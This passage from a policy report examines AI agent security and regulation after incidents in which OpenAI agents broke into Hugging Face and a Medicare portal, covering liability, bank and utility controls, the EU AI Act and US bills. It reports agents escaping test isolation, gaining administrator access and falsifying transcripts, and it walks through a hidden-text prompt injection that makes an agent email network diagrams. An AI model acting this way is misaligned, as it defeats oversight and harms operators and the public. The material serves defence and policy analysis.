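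Two British parliamentary committees also want developers to bear more responsibility. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and less ability to prevent harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies internal deployment, training and containment as gaps in British law. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee calls for a clear liability regime and a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing. A power to pause could have helped in early July, but only if the regulator had known about the May warnings.

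Liability is unusually simple in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents. If the water utility gave a commercial agent broad permissions and the agent broke into a neighbouring utility, the developer would know more about the model's behaviour, but the utility would have chosen the permissions. The utility would have less reason to limit those permissions if only the developer were liable, but holding only the utility liable could punish it for behaviour it had no way to predict.

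Another objection is that the threat of prison could discourage AI companies from building the data centres that the government wants in Australia, as HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* notes. Companies could train their models elsewhere, but that would not protect Australian systems, because agents can reach them over the internet, as OpenAI's agents did with the Medicare portal.

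The more serious objection is that heavy liability could discourage companies from reporting incidents. Suppose outsiders discover only one in 20 unreported incidents, and a reported incident costs a company A$10 million in penalties. Staying silent would then cost less on average unless the penalty for concealment exceeded A$200 million. If legal protections reduced the cost of a reported incident to A$1 million, a concealment penalty of just over A$20 million would be enough to make reporting cheaper.

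The Australian parliamentary committee that held the October hearing proposes such protections in its final report. Regulators could not use the information in a company's mandatory incident report to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently and penalise it for what they found, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants evaluators inside AI companies, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. An independent investigation needs evidence from outside the company's report, which these evaluators could provide. In a case like the Medicare breach, which the victim had not noticed, the evaluators might be the only people other than the company's own staff who could do so.

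## Limits on AI agents inside banks and infrastructure operators

An agent that a bank or power company runs for itself starts inside the network, usually with a valid password, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The organisation decides what its agent's password gives access to. In November 2026, several American banks were reducing their agents' access because of the OpenAI incidents.

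### What American banks changed

*US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Reuters, 23 November 2026) described new limits that several large and mid-sized banks had placed on agents they built themselves. All major US banks use agents, including in payments and wealth management. After the Hugging Face intrusion, several banks set up teams to study how OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses.

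The report relies on unnamed banking and industry sources and does not say which bank took which step. Some steps have more support than others:

- Four sources described limits on what agents can access, including separation from critical systems. Four also mentioned reviews of "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it has started.
- Three said that banks had tested, reinforced or extended existing controls as needed. These controls keep passwords, activity records and security systems out of agents' reach.
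- Two said that banks were bringing agents into their existing identity-management programmes. Two described narrower credentials and test environments kept apart from daily operations.
- One mentioned limits on how long an agent may run, and one mentioned tests of backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

If only one source described a step, it may be the practice of just one bank. Reuters also reported that no bank had yet been affected by such an incident, so the banks were reacting to failures at other companies.

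One source concluded from the July events that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. Most of the banks' steps follow from this. An instruction to stay away from the payment system works only if the model understands and obeys it, but an agent whose credentials do not open that system would have to find another way in.

### Official guidance and its legal force

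National cyber agencies had recommended most of these steps before the banks took them. For physical equipment, the main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment, such as generators and valves. The agencies say operators typically run predictive models, trained on sensor data, close to the equipment, and use language models on exported data in the business network. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, because the models can invent plausible but false information.

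The agencies' most useful advice is to have the control network send readings out to a separate store, where the AI system can use them, and to give the AI system no standing connection back to the network. An intruder who took over the AI system would get a copy of the readings but no direct path to the equipment. If an AI system does influence the equipment, the agencies want a person involved in the decision and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

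The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is still the fullest advice on agents in offices and data centres. The US standards institute NIST has since published *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity that draws on public comments on Booth and colleagues' draft. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* dates the post to 27 August.

| Guidance | For whom | Force |
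|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners on operational technology | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Voluntary, according to its own disclaimer |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners on agents | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Recommendations |
| NIST on agent identity | Organisations that deploy agents | Advice in a blog post |
| Booth and colleagues on identity standards | Industry and other commenters | Draft that asks questions and sets no requirements |

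NIST plans to turn the draft into a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the draft, so demand for such a guide is strong. But the project page of the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, listed no finished guide in November. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's separate listening sessions on agents were for financial services, health care and education, and did not name power or water companies.

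None of these documents is binding on banks or utilities, although other laws may require similar controls. The banks also use agents for payments, even though the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks. A large bank with a big security team may be able to justify this, but a small electricity distributor or the hypothetical water utility has more reason to follow the advice as written.

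### How the main controls work

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to collect loan applicants' documents, check their stated income and draft recommendations. The bank first gives the agent its own identity, linked to the team responsible for it. NIST warns that many people instead give an agent their own password, or run it on their computer under their own account. The agent can then open everything that person can. Reuters reports that banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. This is difficult because the login is valid. The bank would have to look for other signs, such as hundreds of requests a minute, which is more than a person could type.

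The second control is a credential that expires quickly. Many programs log in with a fixed key or a "bearer token", a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. People leave these strings in settings files and logs. A thief who finds a one-year key halfway through its life can use it for six months, whereas a token that lasts 15 minutes will probably have expired before anyone finds it in an old log. The bank can also require the agent to prove that it holds a separate secret key, which it never sends, so that a copied token is useless on its own. Neither measure helps if the agent itself misbehaves, because it can request a new token.

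The bank therefore also sets permissions for each tool, which is a function the agent can call, such as "read application" or "send email". Software outside the model compares each call with a list of approved tools and blocks the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the list to also specify versions, since an update can change what a tool does. The loan agent could read the application it is working on, but not every customer's file, and it would have no tool for moving money. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) suggests that companies write such limits into their contracts with AI suppliers, including read-only access by default, caps on transactions and a way to reverse changes.

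Even tight permissions can fail. NIST points out that an agent looking for a way to finish its task may exploit a software flaw or pick up an "orphaned" credential, one that still works although nobody is responsible for it any more. If a bank restricts its agent but leaves an old administrator password in a shared folder, the agent may be able to use that password to get around the restrictions. Securing an agent therefore includes routine cleanup, such as removing old credentials, in systems the agent was never supposed to use.

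For actions the bank cannot undo, such as deleting records, the software holds the agent's request until an employee approves it. The employee should see the exact action, because the agent's summary may be wrong. If there are too many requests, tired employees may approve them without checking. NIST compares this with an attack in which thieves send repeated login prompts until the user taps "approve". One remedy under development is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. The bank could then ask for new approval only when the agent departs from the plan. Mayer Brown suggests matching oversight to factors such as how reversible an action is and how sensitive the data are, so that staff could check a sample of the minor actions afterwards.

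Approval dialogues create a risk because agents can also use them to request information. If an employee types a password into one, the agent gains that employee's access and is no longer limited by its own separate identity.

To keep the logs reliable, the tools and the software around them record each action on a server the agent cannot write to. Each entry shows which agent acted, what it did in which system, and who approved it. Investigators can compare these entries with the agent's own account, which may be false. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also have a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They admit that complete logs are hard to use, since agents produce long and repetitive records. A bank might keep everything but send investigators only the tool calls,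 blocked requests and permission changes.

The last control is shutting the agent down, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended in general terms in July. Other agents it started and jobs it scheduled can keep running after the bank closes the program, so the bank also has to cancel the agent's credentials, stop every process it created and prevent it from starting again. Someone then has to do the agent's work. If the bank shuts down an agent that screens payments for fraud, it must either delay payments or let them through unchecked. A manager who dislikes both choices may wait too long, which is a good reason to rehearse the backup process along with the shutdown.

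### How a document can misdirect an agent with valid credentials

These controls matter most when an agent follows instructions from the wrong person. For example, an electricity distributor might use an agent to read inspection reports and plan maintenance. An attacker who breaks into a contractor's email could add a paragraph in white text to a transformer inspection report, with an instruction to send the current network diagrams to the contractor's new address before filing the report.

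1. The agent opens the report, because reading reports is its job.
2. The software gives the model the report together with the distributor's own instructions. Both reach the model as text, and it has no dependable way to tell which text it should obey.
3. The model treats the hidden paragraph as part of the task and calls the email tool.
4. The mail server checks the agent's credential, finds that it allows sending email, and sends the diagrams.

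Every identity check worked. The credential proved which agent made the request, but not that the distributor wanted the email sent. A short-lived credential would have made no difference, because the agent used its own credential. In the log, the email would look like an ordinary message to a known contractor.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend filtering hostile text and setting a clear order of priority among instructions, so that the distributor's rules outrank anything in a report. They say that controls on incoming text can "partially mitigate" many common risks. A filter has to recognise an attack in any wording, and an attacker can keep rewording it. Booth and colleagues also asked industry how to limit the damage after such an attack succeeds, which depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do.

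The agencies suggest giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The distributor could have one agent read each report and fill in a form with fixed fields for the transformer's number, its oil temperature and a code for each defect. A second agent, which never sees the report, would draft the work order from the form. A request in the report to send diagrams would not reach the second agent, because the form has no field for it. An attacker could still enter a false temperature, so the distributor should check the reported temperature against the transformer's own sensor. CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors.

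Instructions can reach the model through tools as well as documents, because a tool from an outside supplier can include them in its reply. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and more often pick tools that are described persuasively. They therefore recommend plain, standardised descriptions, as well as checking what the tools return.

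### What the distributor's agent could damage

Suppose the distributor first runs the agent under the account of a senior maintenance planner, who can change work orders, buy parts and connect remotely to a workstation in the control network. The distributor then gives the agent its own restricted identity instead.

| Area | With the planner's full account | With the restricted identity |
|---|---|---|
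| Network diagrams and equipment lists | Read all of them and email them to anyone | Read records for the current job, with no email tool |
| Inspections and repairs | Cancel or reschedule any of them | Draft changes for a planner to accept |
| Spare parts | Spend up to the planner's limit | Suggest a part |
| Control network | Use the planner's remote connection to change alarm settings or switch equipment | Read a copy of sensor data, with no connection back |
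| Records of its actions | Delete those the planner can delete | None, because it cannot write to the log server |

With the full-access account, a misdirected agent could cut off customers, hide a fault by changing an alarm, or move a planned disconnection so that a repair crew arrives at a live line. The crew should test the line before touching it, but that test would be the last safeguard. Stolen diagrams could cause harm more slowly. CISA and its partners list them among the data most valuable to attackers because they stay useful for years.

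The restricted agent can still do harm by giving bad advice. If a false report leads it to classify a transformer as healthy, it may not draft a repair. Human approval is a poor defence against such omissions because the planner reviews only the repairs the agent drafts. Requiring someone to inspect every transformer by a certain date, whatever the agent recommends, would limit the damage.

The restrictions take staff time. If the agent drafts 60 work orders a day and a planner spends two minutes reviewing each, that takes two hours a day. The agent will also sometimes need a record outside its permissions, perhaps because a transformer is overheating after a change at a neighbouring substation. If this happens with one job in ten, someone must decide on six access requests a day. The distributor must also build and maintain the separate data store. It should also have planners do some of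 the work without the agent, because CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails.

This delay matters little for routine maintenance. In a fictional example from the same guidance, an operator wants to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15% by using an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Waiting four hours for approval would use less than 1% of the warning time. The system also needs only data on the generator's performance and maintenance, not control of the generator.

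If a storm causes 40 faults in an hour, crews could be left waiting for the duty manager to approve every draft. The distributor could let the agent send crews to faults without approval until the morning, while still keeping it away from the controls. The distributor should decide this before the storm season, because people under pressure tend to grant broad rights and forget to remove them.

### Agents that customers bring with them

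According to Reuters, US banks were already blocking outside agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, called it "just too risky" to let any outside agent into the company. Customers can get around such a block by giving an agent their password, because the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The NIST project does not yet cover agents from untrusted outside sources.

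Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators addressed consumers' AI agents in a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, sent through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the regulators expect firms that bring personal agents to the British market to contact them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and reassess the product when it changes. They also want early contact from banks and telecommunications companies that plan to work with providers of such agents.

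The letter sets out expectations under existing law and does not cover the agents a bank runs internally. Malcolm (2026) writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data* that the data protection regulator will publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. The advice to reassess after changes would also suit internal agents. If a supplier's update removes a confirmation step, the loan agent has more power than the bank approved, even though its job is the same.

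### Evidence that the controls work

It is too early to credit the banks' new measures with preventing incidents. No bank had been affected, but this is weak evidence that the measures work, because the same was apparently true before the banks tightened their controls. The sources who spoke to Reuters described tests but gave no results.

The evidence for some of the measures comes from older software. NIST says the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens have been the root cause of many serious security incidents, so shorter lifetimes address a known problem. Experience with login prompts shows how approval can fail. Neither kind of evidence establishes how often these measures would stop an agent searching for a way around them.

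The July incident provides more direct evidence about isolation, because some of OpenAI's agents escaped it. They were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so a loan agent is much less likely to try to escape. But the incident shows that a bank should not rely on isolation alone.

Testing the agents themselves is difficult. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that current methods can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. Even if none of the 1,000 hostile documents a bank tests compromises its agent, a different document written by an attacker might.

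Some of the controls are easier to test because they do not depend on the model's behaviour. The bank can log in with the agent's credential and try to open the payment system, present an expired token, or try to change a log entry. It can time a shutdown and count the processes still running afterwards. A distributor can check whether its data store accepts any connection back into the control network. These tests give fairly clear results, and staff can repeat them after every update. They cannot reveal unknown flaws that a capable agent might find. To look for those, a bank could have a frontier model attack a copy of its agent platform, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its own research platform.

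## Binding security duties in the EU and the United States

The official guidance on agents is not binding on banks and utilities, but companies that develop frontier models have some legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed ones, and California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, although its members had proposed several ways to suspend a dangerous model.

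### The AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that includes today's frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add other models because of their abilities. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, written before August 2026, the law firm CMS sees little doubt that Mythos Preview qualifies, because the Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities as a relevant risk.

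Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The developer must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty mainly concerns theft and tampering. A developer that protected its weights but sold access to a criminal could still satisfy it, though it might breach the duty to reduce systemic risks.

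Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity but does not specify what engineers must build. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, while Meta declined. Developers that follow the Code can use it to show compliance with Article 55, while those that did not sign must show compliance another way.

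Under the Code, a developer first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect given what its models can do. The Code does not name state intelligence services, but Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 makes it hard for the company to argue that it does not expect them.

The developer then chooses measures to meet the goal. The Code lists several kinds and accepts alternatives that achieve the same aims:

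- **Weights:** The developer keeps a register of the devices that hold copies of unreleased weights, encrypts the copies, and restricts who can move them and who can enter the rooms where they are.
- **Interfaces:** Only people and programs with explicit permission can reach the weights, and the developer reviews these permissions regularly.
- **Insiders:** The developer checks the backgrounds of people with access and trains staff to recognise insider threats. It also takes precautions against a model copying its own weights out of the company.
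- **Testing:** Security teams attack the developer's own network and buildings to find weak points, and outsiders review the defences if the company lacks the expertise.

The Code sensibly counts the model itself as a possible insider. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters without help from an employee. The Code exempts a model from these measures if it is weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from it.

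The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted roughly from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code does not require the developer to warn the victim, although that was the most important warning in the Medicare case.

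### Enforcement and the dispute over unreleased models

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and tell a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CMS notes that a developer can also be fined up to 3% for refusing to make a model available for evaluation.

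The AI Office has begun by requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a mid-October report, *EU Questions OpenAI, Anthropic Over AI Agent Security Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026). The requests covered the companies' security practices, external evaluations and monitoring of how people use their models, and followed incidents in which the companies' agents broke into outside systems. A request for information does not establish a violation, but the answers could help the Commission decide whether to evaluate a model.

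The companies have a serious legal argument that the Act does not cover unreleased research models, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. If the exclusion covers that model, the Act does not regulate the less guarded version that broke into another company, only the version with strong safeguards that customers use.

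There are also arguments for a wider reading. The Act's preamble describes managing systemic risk as a task for the model's whole life. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The notice rule therefore covers some unreleased models, but this does not show that every duty in Article 55 applies to them, because the Commission could need early notice only to prepare for a release.

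The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to collect reliable data. An agent's unplanned escape from a hacking test into Hugging Face's servers fits that definition poorly, even though the agent was operating outside the laboratory.

The Commission would have an easier case with models that were already on sale in the EU at the time of the tests, because the duty to manage their risks continues after release. Anthropic's incidents, for example, involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an internal model. The company could still reply that it was testing an experimental configuration of the released models.

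The Act can apply to a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use its AI system's output. CMS thinks it is unclear whether this covers a model that the developer blocks in Europe but that someone uses to hack European systems. An attacker in another country could, for example, use such a model to harm a European power company.

### High-risk AI in critical infrastructure

The AI Act separately regulates AI systems according to their use. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of a high-risk system must make it resistant to attacks such as tampering with its training data, build in logging, and design it so that people can oversee it. The operator must assign competent people to that oversight and monitor how the system works.

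The hypothetical water utility's record-keeping agent would probably not be high-risk, because nobody relies on it to keep the water safe. A system that monitors water pressure would be high-risk, since the Act's preamble gives that as an example. The preamble also excludes tools that serve only cybersecurity purposes, so a model that scans the utility's software for flaws would not be high-risk.

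These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the EU's Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force and postponed them. According to The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Other EU cybersecurity law still applies to large utilities, but the specific rules for their AI safety components will take effect 16 months later than planned.

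### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A specialised startup that used less computing power could therefore train a dangerous model and face few of these duties.

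The developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft or modification. Neither state specifies how strong the protection has to be, so a cautious company that promises a lot can have stricter legal duties than a careless one that promises little. The low scores Stelling and colleagues gave such policies suggest that this is a real weakness.

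The two states differ more on incident reporting. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives it 72 hours. In California, stolen weights or a loss of control count as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a spy could copy a frontier model without the developer having to report it. The Medicare intrusion would probably not have required a report either.

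Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California has no such requirement. The audits should show whether a company follows its own framework, but they do little to correct a weak framework, since a company can comply with it fully. Tam also describes a narrower Connecticut law that focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblower protections.

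California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which CMS calls "hardly a major disincentive". CMS also points out that the law does not forbid releasing a model with catastrophic risks. The developer only has to review its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release it. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, a signatory may put a model on the market only if the signatory itself judges the remaining risk acceptable.

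### Who could suspend a model under the federal proposals

In June, the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's newest models under export rules that Congress had not written for this purpose. Several proposals would create a dedicated power to suspend models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the decision to the commerce secretary. Anthropic's draft bill would leave it to a judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block models.

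| Proposal | Who could order a suspension | What they would have to show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | In the House since July, under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk at the same level, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | Company proposal, circulated in October |
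| Senate drafts | The federal government, with some role for the courts | Unsettled in September | Not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary, through CISA | A covered incident, such as a loss of control, or unintended AI conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | In a House committee since July |

The FRONTIER Act's standard is looser than the ordinary meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale. A secretary could therefore argue that a model with strong attack abilities and weak safeguards already poses such a risk, even if nobody is planning an attack.

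The bill lets the secretary start with a provisional order, but normally only after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary must explain why in writing. The order must also describe the conduct that creates the risk and state what would end the restriction. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not explain why its restriction was necessary.

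If Commerce served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If the developer made the request on the last day, the decision could come as late as 10 April. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April unless the secretary had replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

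Until a final order was issued, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An 18-day suspension like the one in June could therefore begin and end without ordinary judicial review. The developer would still have better protection than Anthropic had, because it would know the reasons for the order and the secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

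The order could also cover only part of a model's use, because the bill allows restrictions on "particular persons or categories of persons" and on particular "channels of access". Commerce could, for example, require a developer to cut off unverified API users while hospitals and utilities kept their access. That would be a much better response to a jailbreak than June's ban on all foreigners. But the bill doesn't forbid categories based on nationality, so a secretary could still try to draft a similar ban.

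The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge in court an export control that rested substantially on such a risk. The clause would be less useful to developers if officials gave another reason, such as the danger that a foreign military intelligence service would use the model, which was one of Lutnick's two legal grounds.

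### A judge or an official

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use the same hazard level but differ on who must be convinced before a model is suspended. Under the draft, Commerce could not suspend a model by itself, and other agencies could not suspend one at all. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Commerce would have to go to a federal judge even after determining that a model posed an imminent risk.

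Review by a judge would offer some protection against political decisions, which Anthropic has good reason to want after the June order and its dispute with the Pentagon. The main drawback is delay, because officials would need to prepare evidence that a judge without technical training could assess. The delay could be short, since federal judges already issue emergency orders within a day or so when lawyers show that waiting would cause irreparable harm. As a compromise, Commerce could suspend a model for a few days while a judge considered the evidence.

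Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the draft comes from a company it would regulate. The high hazard level would suit any developer, since none of the 2025 or 2026 break-ins the companies have disclosed came near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

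The Senate negotiators considered a different approach, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators also wanted to involve federal courts, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). A duty of care applies all the time, so officials could question weak security without first predicting a disaster. But developers would be unsure what counts as reasonable until regulators or courts had decided some cases.

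### The kill switch and the testing exception

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to stop or limit their models. It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, if they earn at least $500 million a year. After a covered incident, Homeland Security could order a company to limit access, reduce computing power, disable one ability or shut the system down, in proportion to the danger. The company, not the government, would carry out the order.

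Several of the triggers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) do not require anyone to be hurt. For example, Homeland Security could act if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or ignored instructions in a critical infrastructure setting. The explicit mention of critical infrastructure makes the bill the most directly relevant to utilities. The bill also recognises that a shutdown could itself disrupt critical infrastructure, and lists switching to a backup or earlier version among the possible measures.

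The bill might not have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to other parties. The attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. A printed version of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which may explain the exception. The sponsors could fix the exception by exempting a test only while it stays inside its intended environment.

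The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it expressly covers development and internal use. But Commerce could have stopped OpenAI's tests in July only if the secretary had known about the agents' earlier escapes and found a risk of catastrophic harm.

### Audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act

Commerce might have learned of those escapes through the bill's reporting rules. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which includes a loss of control or any unauthorised access to weights. Unlike California's law, the bill would not require an injury. OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion 29 days after documenting it. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that one agent reading files on a government portal does not qualify. Even if the developer did report the incident, Commerce might not pass the report on to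 the victim.

Under the bill, a developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual outside audit of whether it follows its own framework. One with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess whether the framework is good enough. That organisation would report at least every six months and have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary.

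The second review could correct the main weakness of a compliance audit, but its standard is vague. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could disagree widely about the value of faster medical research or the chance of a successful attack on a power grid. Weak security could also pass because of optimistic forecasts of the benefits, even if the developer could cheaply improve it.

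The bill lets officials raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, which could create another gap. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

### The bills' prospects

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote on 10 September that senators might introduce their bipartisan AI safety bill the following week. It had not become law by December. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several other proposals, including the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST develop ways to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States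 Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

The main dispute is over state law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the Act targets. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, wants one national standard because different state rules are costly, especially for small companies. But the Act's main duties apply to very large developers, which can afford to comply with several laws.

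Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, told the same panel that even a three-year ban on state rules would be too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act limited the ban to three years, but the July text has no end date. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), advocacy groups called on Congress to set minimum standards that states can exceed, with the government rather than the companies writing the rules.

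Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, moved towards that position in November. Her revised outline would replace only weaker state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill text had not yet followed. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Ted Lieu, who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which unpassed bills must be reintroduced.

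Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but they may still need Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan interest to create some openings, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

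### One attack on a power grid

A hypothetical attack shows how differently these rules would work. In March, a developer's tests show that its hosted model can take over a common type of substation controller, which no publicly available tool can do. In April, a criminal group uses the model through false accounts to attack an electricity distributor, with a person approving each stage. The attack cuts power to 300,000 homes for two days. Fourteen people die, 30 are seriously injured, and the damage comes to $600 million.

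| Law or proposal | After the test in March | After the attack in April |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the model is on sale there | The Commission can require better safeguards or restrict the model | The developer reports the deaths and may face a fine |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must follow its own framework, but the state cannot stop sales | Probably no duty to report |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could restrict the model | An order remains possible if a larger attack threatens |
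| Anthropic's draft | A judge could suspend the model if the risk is imminent | The same, if a larger attack threatens |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No power to intervene | Probably none, because the users intended the attack |

The 44 casualties and $600 million in damage fall short of the threshold in California's definition, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. California's definition also covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person approved each stage. The toll exceeds the Kill Switch Act's 10 deaths and $100 million, but that trigger is for conduct nobody intended, and the model did what its users asked. A deadly blackout could therefore occur without clearly meeting the hazard level in any of these American laws or bills.

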